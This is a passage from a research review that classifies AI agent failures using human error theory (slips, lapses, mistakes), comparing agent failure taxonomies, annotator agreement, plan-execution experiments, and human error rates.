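All 170 trajectories can be roughly sorted using the AgentRx figures. Converted from percentages back into counts, the figures include about 52 misinterpretations of tool output and 13 wrong plans. If all of these are mistakes, they account for 38% of the total. Another 41 failures (24%) are departures from instructions or a plan, which could be slips, lapses or violations. Only one is an invalid tool call. In about 45 cases (26%), the obstacle was largely outside the agent, such as an incomplete request or a broken connection. The remainder are mostly cases where the agent invented or left out information, which have no obvious place in Reason's scheme.

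The share of mistakes depends heavily on whose definitions we use. Acting sensibly on a misread tool output is a mistake by Reason's definition, but Norman classed some errors of this kind as slips. If we classed all 52 misinterpretations as slips, mistakes would fall from 38% of the failures to 8%.

### Labels that combine different errors

"Tool error" is the clearest case of a label that covers both slips and mistakes. *ACCORD* (2026) uses one label for choosing the wrong function for an intended action and for sending arguments in the wrong format. An agent that replies to an email instead of forwarding it may have misunderstood the task or the tool, which would be a mistake. If it chose the right function but left out a bracket, it may have made a slip. A developer might fix the first problem with better documentation and the second with an automatic format check.

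Li and colleagues do separate these cases. They assign a failure to the planning stage if the agent chooses a bad tool while planning, and to the execution stage if it chooses the right tool but sends malformed arguments. This is an improvement, but it doesn't identify slips, because malformed arguments are a slip only if the agent knew the correct format.

An example from TRAIL shows how misleading a label can be. The agent wrote that it would call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code printed the task on the screen and never made the call. The annotators labelled this a tool selection error, under the heading of reasoning. It is a candidate slip by the named-action test, since the agent stated the right choice and then did something else.

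The other example shows the opposite. An agent wanted to print the first 20 entries in a list of a project's files, but the list was one long piece of text. Its code printed the first 20 characters instead, each on its own line, starting with the letters of the word "Directory". The annotators called this a formatting error. The output did look wrong, but this was probably a mistake, because the agent wrote the code it meant to write and misjudged the kind of data it had.

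Failures to follow instructions also fall into more than one category. An agent may print too much because it lost track of the limit, misjudged how long the output would be, or decided the limit didn't matter. Reason would call these a lapse, a mistake and a violation.

Researchers also use the word "execution" in different ways, which adds to the confusion. In *UniACE* (2026), execution-level failures are timeouts, step limits and context overflow, while malformed output and invalid tool calls are decision-level failures. *Agent S* (2024), which describes an agent that operates a computer, defines an execution error as making an incorrect decision or failing to adjust. Reason would classify most of these errors as mistakes. The study's closest category to a slip is the grounding error, in which the agent reasons correctly and the target is visible, but the agent fails to interact with it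 accurately.

The labels in *BenchTrace* (2026) look much closer to the human ones. They separate system failures, caused by the environment or interface, from flawed high-level strategy and incorrect low-level actions. But a low-level action can be incorrect because the agent misunderstood what the action would do, as with the quoted delete commands that emptied whole drives. The level at which an error occurs therefore helps identify its type but isn't enough to determine it.

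*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) warns that ambiguous classifications can conflate a bad plan with bad execution. One remedy is to compare what the agent said with what it did at every step. To do this, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) extracts each thought and the action that followed it, then asks a language model whether the tool used matches the agent's intention. This is close to automating the named-action test and has the same weakness, since the written thought may not be the real intention.

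### Harness faults, task defects and coordination

Many recorded failures aren't the agent's errors, at least if the agent acted reasonably on what it knew. Li and colleagues attribute 47.5% of their GitHub records to conditions outside the agent's control, such as a service that has changed or stopped working.

*Verifying the Verifiers* separates failures caused by an agent's limitations from those caused by task defects, such as ambiguous instructions, broken environments or tests that give inconsistent results. If researchers count a task defect as the agent's error, they will probably overcount its mistakes, because the agent will appear to have carried out the wrong plan.

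Harness faults are harder to classify because this analysis counts the harness as part of the agent. Losing an instruction in compaction is therefore the agent's lapse. But when the harness loses its network connection, no plan or memory has failed in Reason's sense. A reasonable test is whether the faulty part was storing or carrying out an intention. By that test, an unreachable web service is an external fault.

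Coordination failures fit Reason's scheme worst, because it describes one person with one plan. Suppose one agent drafts an invoice and another handles email, and each assumes that the other will send the invoice. Both may follow sensible plans without a slip, and the invoice still doesn't get sent. The main problem is that nobody assigned the job, although one could call each agent's assumption a knowledge-based mistake.

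The design of the team also affects which labels can occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their own private information. Some of their failures, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful capability, have no MAST label. The failures that MAST labels as lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps don't arise in the same way when each agent holds its own context. Two of these three labels are the ones in MAST that look most like lapses, so a count of lapses depends partly on how developers connected the agents.

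### Counting every error or only the decisive one

A taxonomy that counts only the error that ruined the task will miss most slips that the agent corrected. If the guest making tea pours milk into the wrong glass, notices, and then pours some into her cup, a count of ruined cups of tea won't include her slip.

In AgentRx, annotators marked every failure they could find in each trajectory, then chose the decisive one. In the three main groups of tasks, they marked 402 failures in 125 trajectories, so counting only the decisive failures discards 277 of them, or 69%. Some of those 277 were later consequences of the decisive failure rather than slips that the agent corrected.

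*Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed trajectories, counts only the first unsuccessful subtask and explicitly excludes errors that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome, such as a command with the wrong syntax. That is sensible for a study of why agents fail, but a mistyped command is the sort of error most likely to be a slip, and it is easy to correct because the computer usually reports it at once.

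This may partly explain why formatting errors were common in TRAIL, while an invalid tool call was decisive in only one of AgentRx's 170 trajectories. The two studies also used different agents and tasks, and TRAIL's formatting label covers more than tool calls. Still, TRAIL rated about 44% of the errors in the group that includes formatting as low impact, so many of them probably didn't decide the outcome.

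Counting every error can instead inflate the total. *AgentDebug*, the paper that introduced AgentErrorTaxonomy, describes how one root error can spread through later decisions. If an agent misreads a customer's address once and then uses it in six tool calls, an exhaustive count may record seven errors, although six of them follow from the first. Neither count is right for every purpose, and a comparison with human error rates needs both.

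Even the decisive error can be hard to locate. In one trajectory that Barke and colleagues re-examined, annotators from an earlier project had marked as decisive a failure that the system recovered from by switching to a different agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. *CUADebug* (2026), which has human labels for 204 failed computer-use trajectories, notes the opposite danger, that the error that caused the failure may come well before the failure becomes visible.

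### Hollnagel's distinction between form and cause

Hollnagel borrowed two words from biology to separate what an error looks like from why it happened. An error's phenotype is its outward form, such as an omitted action, and its genotype is its cause, such as a distraction. Bolton explains that Hollnagel's list classifies errors by phenotype, while Reason's scheme classifies them by genotype.

Hollnagel built complex forms of error from simple ones. A simple form involves a single action, such as an unplanned step (an intrusion). A capture is a complex form in which several intrusions make up part of another task's action sequence. A recording is enough to identify Hollnagel's capture, but Norman's capture error also requires evidence that habit was the cause.

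Most agent taxonomies list forms and causes of failure side by side, which makes some failures hard to classify. For example, "step repetition" is a form, while "misinterpretation of tool output" is closer to a cause. An agent that repeats a step because it misread the output fits both labels, so annotators may choose between them based more on the labels' wording than on what the agent did.

Li and colleagues point out that a failed tool call could look much the same in the log whether the agent invented an argument, the external service was unavailable, or the service returned a malformed response that the agent didn't check. They therefore record who or what was responsible separately from where the failure occurred. Their largest cluster on GitHub contains 771 failures of action during the execution stage, and they judged that 61% of these originated outside the agent.

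One way to get from the form of a failure to its cause is to repair the suspected cause and run the agent again. *Diagnosing Failure Root Causes in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Systems* (2025) uses targeted repairs to check its annotations. If giving the agent a missing fact makes it succeed, lack of that fact was probably part of the cause. This is stronger evidence than a label based on reading the log. However, a repair can work for a different reason than the one suspected, such as when the extra text reminds the agent of a step it had forgotten. Agents also vary from run to run, so one successful repair could be luck.

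Hollnagel's approach is better for a first pass through the data, because anyone can check a visible departure from a plan. But a slip and a mistake can have the same phenotype, as with the two `settings.py` files.

### How well annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The agent studies report quite high values.

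| Study | What the annotators labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | 15 trajectories, three annotators | 0.88 |
| AgentRx | 30 trajectories, three annotators | 0.89 |
| Verifying the Verifiers | Agent failures versus task defects | 0.93 |
| Li and colleagues | 150 GitHub failures, two annotators | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | 80 records from research papers, two annotators | 0.61 to 0.79 |

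These figures show that people can learn to apply the labels consistently, but they need detailed guidance. In Li and colleagues' pilot, agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4, but it rose after they clarified the definitions and wrote rules for borderline cases. Barke and colleagues gave their annotators a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

TRAIL reports no kappa. Instead, reviewers checked the original annotations for 63 trajectories and changed them for 5% to 6% of the recorded steps. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but the figure overstates agreement for two reasons. The reviewers saw the existing labels, which may have influenced them. Also, only 29% of the steps in the dataset contain an error, so the reviewers often had nothing to disagree about. If all the changes were to steps with errors, the reviewers would have changed the annotations for nearly one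 in five of those steps.

Annotators agree much less when they have to decide freely which step caused a failure. Three experts hired by In and colleagues labeled 289 executions by teams of agents and were deliberately given no guidance on what a correct approach would look like. They disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code.

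This disagreement matters for slips and mistakes because a mistake involves an inadequate plan, and the experts disagreed about which plans were adequate. Slips should be easier to agree on when the trace states the plan, since annotators can compare the action with the agent's own words. If so, annotators applying Reason's categories would agree more on slips with a stated plan than on mistakes. The existing kappas don't test this prediction.

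Bolton considers Reason's GEMS useful, but he calls its distinctions between failure modes for human slips "fuzzy" and blames the scheme's informality. For example, an omission after an interruption can look identical to a loss of intention in the middle of a task. The agent taxonomies have an advantage because they come with explicit boundary rules and measurements of annotator agreement. But some of that agreement comes from choosing labels that annotators can read off a trajectory, which is easier than judging what someone intended.

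Using a language model as the annotator adds another source of error. Deshpande and colleagues tested eight models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the type of an error only 18% of the time on research questions and 5% on software repairs. Nearly every model scored zero at recognising context handling failures, the label in TRAIL that most resembles a lapse. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but an automatic count of lapses needs checking by hand before anyone concludes that agents rarely have them.

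### Whether stronger models make different errors

People often expect weak models to fail because they can't produce a valid tool call, and strong models to fail because they make valid calls in pursuit of a wrong solution. Some evidence supports this. *MASLab* (2025) looked at a 14-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, in a system that requires the model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. Format errors made up 22% to 57% of its failures on three sets of questions. In AgentRx, the older but much larger GPT-4o failed 39 retail tasks, and an invalid tool call was never the decisive error.

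Computer-use agents seem to have changed in a similar way. In the 2024 Agent S study, grounding errors were among the most common, so the agent often chose the right target but clicked in the wrong place. The much stronger models that Ding and colleagues tested in 2026 failed mostly by misreading the screen, and never because they couldn't click in the intended place.

These comparisons are suggestive, but each involves different tasks and harnesses. Harnesses have also improved, and one that forces every tool call into a valid format eliminates malformed calls even if the model is no better. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, still found a recurring cluster of errors in tool calls and their parameters, although it also reports substantial progress on tasks that need only a single exchange. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that certain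 failure patterns recur across model families, which suggests that greater ability doesn't replace one set of errors with an entirely new one.

A category's share of failures can also mislead. Suppose a weak model fails 60 of 100 tasks, half through bad formatting and half through wrong solutions. A stronger model fails 15, one through formatting and 14 through wrong solutions. Wrong solutions have risen from 50% of failures to 93%, yet the stronger model produces fewer than half as many of them. To show that stronger models make more mistakes, a researcher would need to count mistakes per task attempted.

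If the shift is real, it appears to run opposite to the one in humans. Bolton treats slips as the most relevant errors for trained operators, since training should already have taught them the right procedure. In more capable agents, formatting errors seem to disappear while mistakes remain.

The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because a small model's formatting errors may not be slips. A slip is a failure in a practised routine, and a beginner typist who keeps hitting the wrong keys doesn't have one yet. A small model that often gets a format wrong may likewise never have learned it properly. To find out, researchers could run several models on the same tasks in the same harness, count corrected errors as well as decisive ones, and check whether each model had previously produced the format correctly. Malformed calls would be good candidates for slips only if the model had clearly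 mastered the format.

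## Experiments that separate planning from execution

To label a recorded failure, researchers have to judge whether the plan was adequate, which is difficult. They can avoid much of that difficulty by giving the agent a correct plan in advance. If the agent also knows how to do each step, any remaining failure is an error of execution. Three recent studies do this, though they differ greatly in how much they leave the agent to work out.

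### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) reports the strictest separation of planning from execution. It gave models a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model has nothing to decide.

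The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

The models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly when either was the whole task, so an inability to do these steps doesn't explain the failures. When Sinha and colleagues supplied the number directly and asked only for the running total, accuracy declined slowly, though less than in the full task. They concluded that the models struggled to keep track of the total while also looking things up.

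In Reason's scheme, these errors are closest to slips and lapses, because the instructions were adequate and the model could do each part. Reading the wrong line of the dictionary would be a slip. Losing the total resembles a lapse, but the model's last answer was still in its prompt, whereas an instruction lost in compaction is not. Some recorded errors were of a different sort, because Qwen3-8B often wrote out the whole sum when the rules allowed only the answer, and this counted as a failure even if the sum was right.

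The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a counter that only goes up by one, and they maintained the count where the running total had failed. Inserting blocks of other text into the prompt harmed the counter far more than it harmed the processing of the current item, which is further evidence that keeping track is more fragile than processing each item.

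### Small error rates over many steps

Sinha and colleagues use a simple formula to relate errors on single steps to failures on whole tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for the number of steps gives

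H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and H is rounded up to a whole step. The next table applies the formula with *s* set to one half.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success is less likely than failure | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 99% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten and makes the feasible task ten times as long, even though a test of single steps shows a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. A slip rate too low to notice in a short conversation can therefore cause most long tasks to fail.

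The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant and that the agent never corrects one. It therefore underestimates agents that correct themselves. An agent that is 99% accurate but repairs nine in ten of its errors would do about as well as a 99.9% accurate agent that repairs none. When accuracy falls during a task, the formula overestimates how long the agent will last. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on its first step and would have lasted 69 turns at a steady 99% accuracy, but its accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, and it lasted fewer than 15.

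### Errors that make further errors more likely

Accuracy might fall simply because the prompt gets longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of those were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

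Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but also got worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that after many wrong answers another wrong answer becomes more likely.

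This pattern comes from the task itself, unlike a capture error, which comes from a habit that a person built up before the task. None of Norman's other types of slip quite matches it either. Sinha and colleagues also point out that people usually get better at a simple task as they repeat it.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models could write a reasoning trace in each turn. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have favored correct results over likely continuations. The harness also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the models reason afresh in each turn.

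Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Another test gave them a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's to about one in 540. The models may have made other errors and corrected them while reasoning. There appear to be no published results on the running total for the frontier models of 2026.

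Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work, using the annotated failures behind AgentErrorTaxonomy. They estimated that 48% of the failures in the simulated household, 33% in online shopping and 20% in general assistant tasks resembled it. This evidence is much weaker. They searched for descriptions of agents repeating their earlier errors, but an agent may also repeat an error because it still holds the wrong belief that caused it, in which case the repeated errors are all mistakes rather than slips.

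### Web agents with human subgoals

Keeping a running total is unlike the work people usually give agents. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, supplied plans for 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had marked the points each task has to pass through. The researchers had a model turn these into lists of subgoals, about three per task, and then corrected the lists by hand. One subgoal was to go to the page for buying electronic gift cards, and the agent had to work out which links and buttons would get it there.

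Even with these plans, an agent using GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks, compared with 29.2% of the tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a task has three subgoals and the agent is equally likely to complete each one, 38.5% implies about a 73% chance of completing each subgoal. Aghzal and colleagues concluded that low-level execution was the main bottleneck.

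These rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. All three models were small and cheap, and they read a text version of each page without seeing the page itself. GPT-5 nano judged whether the agents had succeeded, including on its own work.

About 34% of all the agents' actions changed nothing on the page, and nearly 17% took place outside the website they were supposed to use. When agents went directly to a web address, 32% of the addresses led nowhere. Few of these failures look like slips. An agent that enters an invented address intends to go there but wrongly believes the page exists. If it guessed from the way such addresses usually look, it made a rule-based mistake. A click that changes nothing is harder to classify, because the agent may have misunderstood the button or forgotten that it had already pressed it.

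The form of an error also depended on how the agent had to express its actions. When the model had to write out both the action and the part of the page it applied to, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked from a numbered list of valid actions. But Aghzal and colleagues report that models choosing from the list tended to pick arbitrarily when they were uncertain, so at least some of the errors remained but no longer showed up as invalid actions.

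Agents also wrote their own plans and revised them once after exploring the site. The revised plans were less similar to the human ones, but the agents completed more of the subgoals in them. Some failures that look like poor execution may therefore come from a plan that doesn't suit the website, even when a person wrote it.

### Agents that declare their own plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, the agent made its own plan, choosing one of four ways to organise the task. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. In a sequential plan, the agent revises the remaining steps after completing each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. In a search plan, the agent tries several rival plans, each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best result.

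The researchers then carried out the plans in two ways. In the first, a generic agent received the plan in its prompt and chose one action at a time, with nothing to make it follow the plan. In the second, the harness used an executor, a program built for that type of plan, to control the order of the work.

Generic agents often departed from their plans. The study used four benchmarks: ALFWorld, a simulated household; Mind2Web and WebArena, which consist of website tasks; and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs. Depending on the model, agents carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order in 42% to 68% of runs on WebArena and 12% to 45% of runs on the other three. On ALFWorld, they did so for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. For two of the three models, this drop is steeper than it would be if the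 agent had the same chance of missing each step.

Checking whether an agent followed its plan was difficult. Two people who examined the same 100 runs agreed on 71% of them, with a kappa of only 0.35, and the automatic checker agreed with each person about as poorly. This is evidence against the expectation that annotators agree more easily when they can compare actions with a stated plan, at least for whole runs. Departures from the plan can also be harmless. In one run, the plan was to put a pillow on the sofa and then fetch another. The agent tried to pick up the second pillow while still holding the first, apparently failed, and went back for it later.

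In the study's main result, matching executors raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows where these figures come from.

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld, % success | SWE-bench Verified, % success |
|---|---|---|
| Generic agent, no plan | 44.0 | 38.4 |
| Generic agent with its own plan in the prompt | 48.0 | 36.0 |
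| Predefined plan on every task | 55.6 | 37.2 |
| Sequential plan on every task | 63.3 | 39.5 |
| Hierarchical plan on every task | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| Search plan on every task | 91.8 | 40.0 |
| The type of plan the model chose, with its matching executor | 72.1 | 41.5 |

The 92% and 44% come from using the best type of plan on every task, regardless of which type the model chose. When the matching executor ran the type the model chose, success was 72.1% and 41.5%. On ALFWorld, the best type was search, which tried about three rival plans per task. Extra attempts alone don't explain its advantage, because the same judge choosing among three generic runs reached only 52.6%. But comparing several plans involves more than faithfully executing one.

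The predefined plan gives the cleanest test of execution because its executor only works through a fixed list. For DeepSeek, it raised success by less than 8 percentage points on ALFWorld and about 1 point on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the generic agent that had a plan. The larger gains came from executors that also revise, divide or compare plans. Working through a fixed list helped Gemma-4-26B much more, raising its success on ALFWorld from 15.3% to 51.5%.

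Putting a plan in the prompt helped DeepSeek only slightly on ALFWorld and not at all on SWE-bench Verified. *Embo-Harness* (2026) similarly reports that a separate planning call took extra time and brought no improvement for recent frontier models that control robots. Those models may already plan well enough as they act.

The declared plans were also not necessarily adequate. On ALFWorld, a language model rated each written plan without seeing the outcome, and its ratings barely predicted success (correlations were no larger than 0.18). A plan that looks good can still fail in the household, so an experimenter who assumes the plan is sound may count some mistakes as execution errors.

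### Running the same task many times

Testing whether an agent repeats an error could also help distinguish slips from mistakes, but none of these experiments was designed to do that. A slip is usually momentary, while a mistake often rests on a belief that persists between runs. An error that recurs across runs therefore looks more like a mistake than a slip.

Anthropic's fellowship programme supported a study that measures this kind of variation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually ran a model at least 30 times on each task and divided its error into two parts:

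error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers report variance as a share of total error. A share of 0 means the model fails the same way every time, and a share near 1 means its failures are almost entirely inconsistent.

For coding agents, they recorded which automated tests the agent's code passed in each run. If the code passes a test with probability *q*, the error is 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so variance's share of the error is *q*. The share is 0.1 if the code fails the test in 27 of 30 runs, and 0.9 if it fails in three. A high share therefore means that the agent is failing at things it usually gets right, as one would expect of slips.

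Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. Runs with more actions than the median had a higher variance share than shorter runs, although the two groups scored about equally well. Larger models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

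These results don't show that long tasks fail mostly through slips, because an agent that is guessing can also make different mistakes from run to run. In the earlier "connection refused" example, the agent restarted the database in one run and changed an environment variable in another, and both errors were mistakes rather than slips. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case longer runs would vary more because of the questions themselves.

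Some slips also recur. Sinha and colleagues found the same trends in the running-total task with the temperature set to zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely word. If they had repeated a run with the same numbers, the model would probably have made the same errors at the same steps. The repetition test would classify these errors as mistakes, although the model had the right plan and the knowledge to carry it out. Researchers who use the test therefore need to change details between runs that don't affect the plan, such as the numbers in the dictionary.

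The measure is also narrower than its name, "incoherence", suggests. One of the researchers, commenting on the blog post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that it differs from whether the errors within one run are related. Self-conditioning is a relation between errors within a run. An agent could repeat one error throughout a run and a different error throughout the next.

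Repetition would be more useful if researchers held the plan fixed. They could keep a trajectory unchanged up to the agent's last stated decision and have the model write the next action 30 times. If 28 of the 30 actions matched the decision but the original action didn't, the original was probably a slip. They could then repeat the sampling from a point before the decision. If the agent reached a different diagnosis each time, it was guessing. This proposed test would work best where the trace states a decision just before the action.

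### Planning inside execution

Sinha and colleagues define execution as carrying out the steps decided in the plan. The other two studies use the word in nearly the same way, but their steps are much larger.

| Study | What is fixed in advance | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Each word to look up and its value | The new total |
| Aghzal and colleagues | About three subgoals per task | Which links and buttons to use, and in what order |
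| *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* | A plan that the agent wrote | How to do each step, and often how to revise the plan |

Each subgoal in a plan is also the goal of a smaller plan. Suppose an agent has to open the page for electronic gift cards. It decides to look under "Gifts", clicks there as intended and finds only wrapping paper. The study would count this failed subgoal as an execution failure. But the agent's smaller plan was wrong, so in Reason's terms this is a mistake.

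*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in longer tasks. An agent's plan often looks valid and fails only when the agent carries it out, because a step was impossible or relied on a wrong assumption about the situation. In one example, a search for a particular restaurant failed and the agent went on to produce an invalid travel itinerary. The failure appeared during execution, but the plan had depended on finding that restaurant.

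"Execution" in these papers therefore covers more than slips. Only the running-total task leaves so little to decide that most of its errors are good candidates for slips or lapses. In the web study, GPT-5 nano left 61.5% of the human plans incomplete, and nobody has reported how many of those failures were slips. To find out, someone would have to compare each wrong action in the failed subgoals with what the agent had just decided to do.

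## Human and agent error rates in routine and unfamiliar work

People rarely make an error in any given routine action, but they are prone to error each time they have to reason through a problem. Because they perform far more routine actions than difficult diagnoses, routine errors can still be more common overall.

### Chances and shares of human error

A table from Reason's book, which the online notes *Human Error* (2005) reproduce, compares the number of errors with the number of opportunities for error. People may make many errors in routine work, but these are a small proportion of the opportunities. Problem solving produces few errors but a high error rate, because it also presents few opportunities.

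The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Handbook* (2009) gives rough error rates for each level. The chance of error is less than 1 in 10,000 in skill-based work under ideal conditions, about 1 in 1,000 in rule-based work, and between 1 in 10 and 1 in 2 in knowledge-based work. The next table applies these rates to an imaginary month of a plant operator's work, using 1 in 10,000 for skill-based work and 1 in 5 for knowledge-based work.

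| Level | Chance of error | Actions in the month | Expected errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 12 | 63% |
| Rule-based | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Knowledge-based | 1 in 5 | 10 | 2 | 11% |

The operator is 2,000 times as likely to err in an unfamiliar diagnosis as in a routine action, but makes six times as many errors in routine actions as in unfamiliar diagnoses. The numbers of actions are invented, but the resulting shares of errors are close to those in *Human Error Types*, an online guide, which puts 61% of errors at the skill-based level, 27% at the rule-based and 11% at the knowledge-based.

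### Why the shares vary between studies

Other studies report very different shares. The table below gives four sets of figures. The first two come from one experiment by the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood, in which 16 students thought aloud while solving two statistics problems.

| Errors counted | Number | Slips and lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics students, every error | 327 | 62% | 25% |
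| Statistics students, errors left uncorrected | 117 | 29% | 40% |
| Nuclear power industry | – | 25% | 75% |
| Errors in spreadsheets | 97 | 16% | 84% |

The student figures are from *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008). Allwood used his own categories, and the table follows Alexander's *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (1998), which equates Allwood's execution errors with slips and his errors of method and higher-level mathematics with mistakes. Skipped steps are in neither column because a student may forget a step or not know it is necessary. They made up 9% of all errors but 25% of those left at the end, because the students found none of them.

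The two rows for the students show that the balance of slips and mistakes depends heavily on when somebody counts the errors. The students made more slips than mistakes, but they corrected most of the slips as they worked, so mistakes outnumbered slips in the finished answers. Similarly, if the imaginary operator caught nine in ten slips before anyone recorded them, slips would fall from 63% of the recorded errors to 15%, without any change in how the operator works.

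This probably explains why slips are scarce in incident reports. Alexander classified 245 reports by airline pilots and found mostly lapses and mistakes. Pilots seem to notice and correct their slips before anything worth reporting happens. Reports can also miss errors that nobody notices. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who had noticed none of them. The researchers estimated that about 51,000 such errors occurred in a year, compared with 36 filed reports.

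The kind of work matters too. In *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, junior doctors' errors in practical procedures were mostly slips and lapses, such as leaving a tourniquet on a patient's arm after inserting a cannula. Their errors in deciding what to do first were mostly rule-based mistakes. The spreadsheet figures in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) come from work in which people spend much of their effort deciding how to calculate something. In an experiment that Alexander summarises, 16 people searching a computer database made 1,277 errors, and slips were the largest group.

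The Department of Energy's figures are hard to reconcile unless some errors go unrecorded. Its handbook puts roughly 90% of a person's daily activity at the skill-based level, which leaves at most 10,000 rule-based actions in every 100,000. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, these would produce at most 10 errors. The handbook attributes 60% of errors in nuclear power to the rule-based level and 25% to the skill-based level, so 10 rule-based errors would imply about four skill-based slips. Four slips in 90,000 routine actions is about 1 in 22,000. Either operators slip that rarely, or they slip about once in 10,000 actions and the records miss about half of the slips.

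Collections of agent failures have the same weakness. They give shares of recorded errors, usually from failed runs, and rarely count the steps that the agents got right. For example, the share of AgentRx failures that are departures from a plan cannot be used to estimate how often an agent departs from its plan.

### How reliable the human rates are

Error rates are less certain than they look in a table of round numbers. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) reviewed research on writing, programming and spreadsheets and found similar rates in all three. People are correct in 99.5% to 99.8% of mechanical actions, such as typing or pointing to a cell, and in 95% to 98% of what he calls complex thoughts, such as a sentence, a line of code or a formula.

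Errors seem about ten times as likely in thinking as in typing, which fits the familiar pattern, but a fair comparison needs opportunities for error of similar size, and a formula takes several keystrokes to enter. If each keystroke is 99.8% accurate, ten in a row are about 98% accurate, and at 99.5% they are about 95% accurate. Typing errors alone could therefore produce the whole difference between the two ranges. They probably don't, since people correct many typing errors and most of the errors in the spreadsheet study were mistakes.

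Typing errors are 20 to 50 times as frequent as the Department of Energy's limit of 1 in 10,000 for skill-based work. This may be partly because the department's figure assumes ideal conditions. The two rates also cover different kinds of action, since a typist makes thousands of keystrokes an hour and an operator opens far fewer valves.

The choice of level can matter more than the choice of unit. Human Cognitive Reliability, a method that nuclear analysts developed in the 1980s, estimates an operator's chance of failure partly from whether the work is skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based. Assigning the wrong level can change the estimate by up to a factor of 100.

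The order of the three levels is therefore better established than any of the numbers. Panko's conclusion that most spreadsheet errors are probably in the "easy parts" does not depend on exact rates. Long formulas are more likely to be wrong than short ones, but spreadsheets contain many more short formulas.

### People and agents playing the same games

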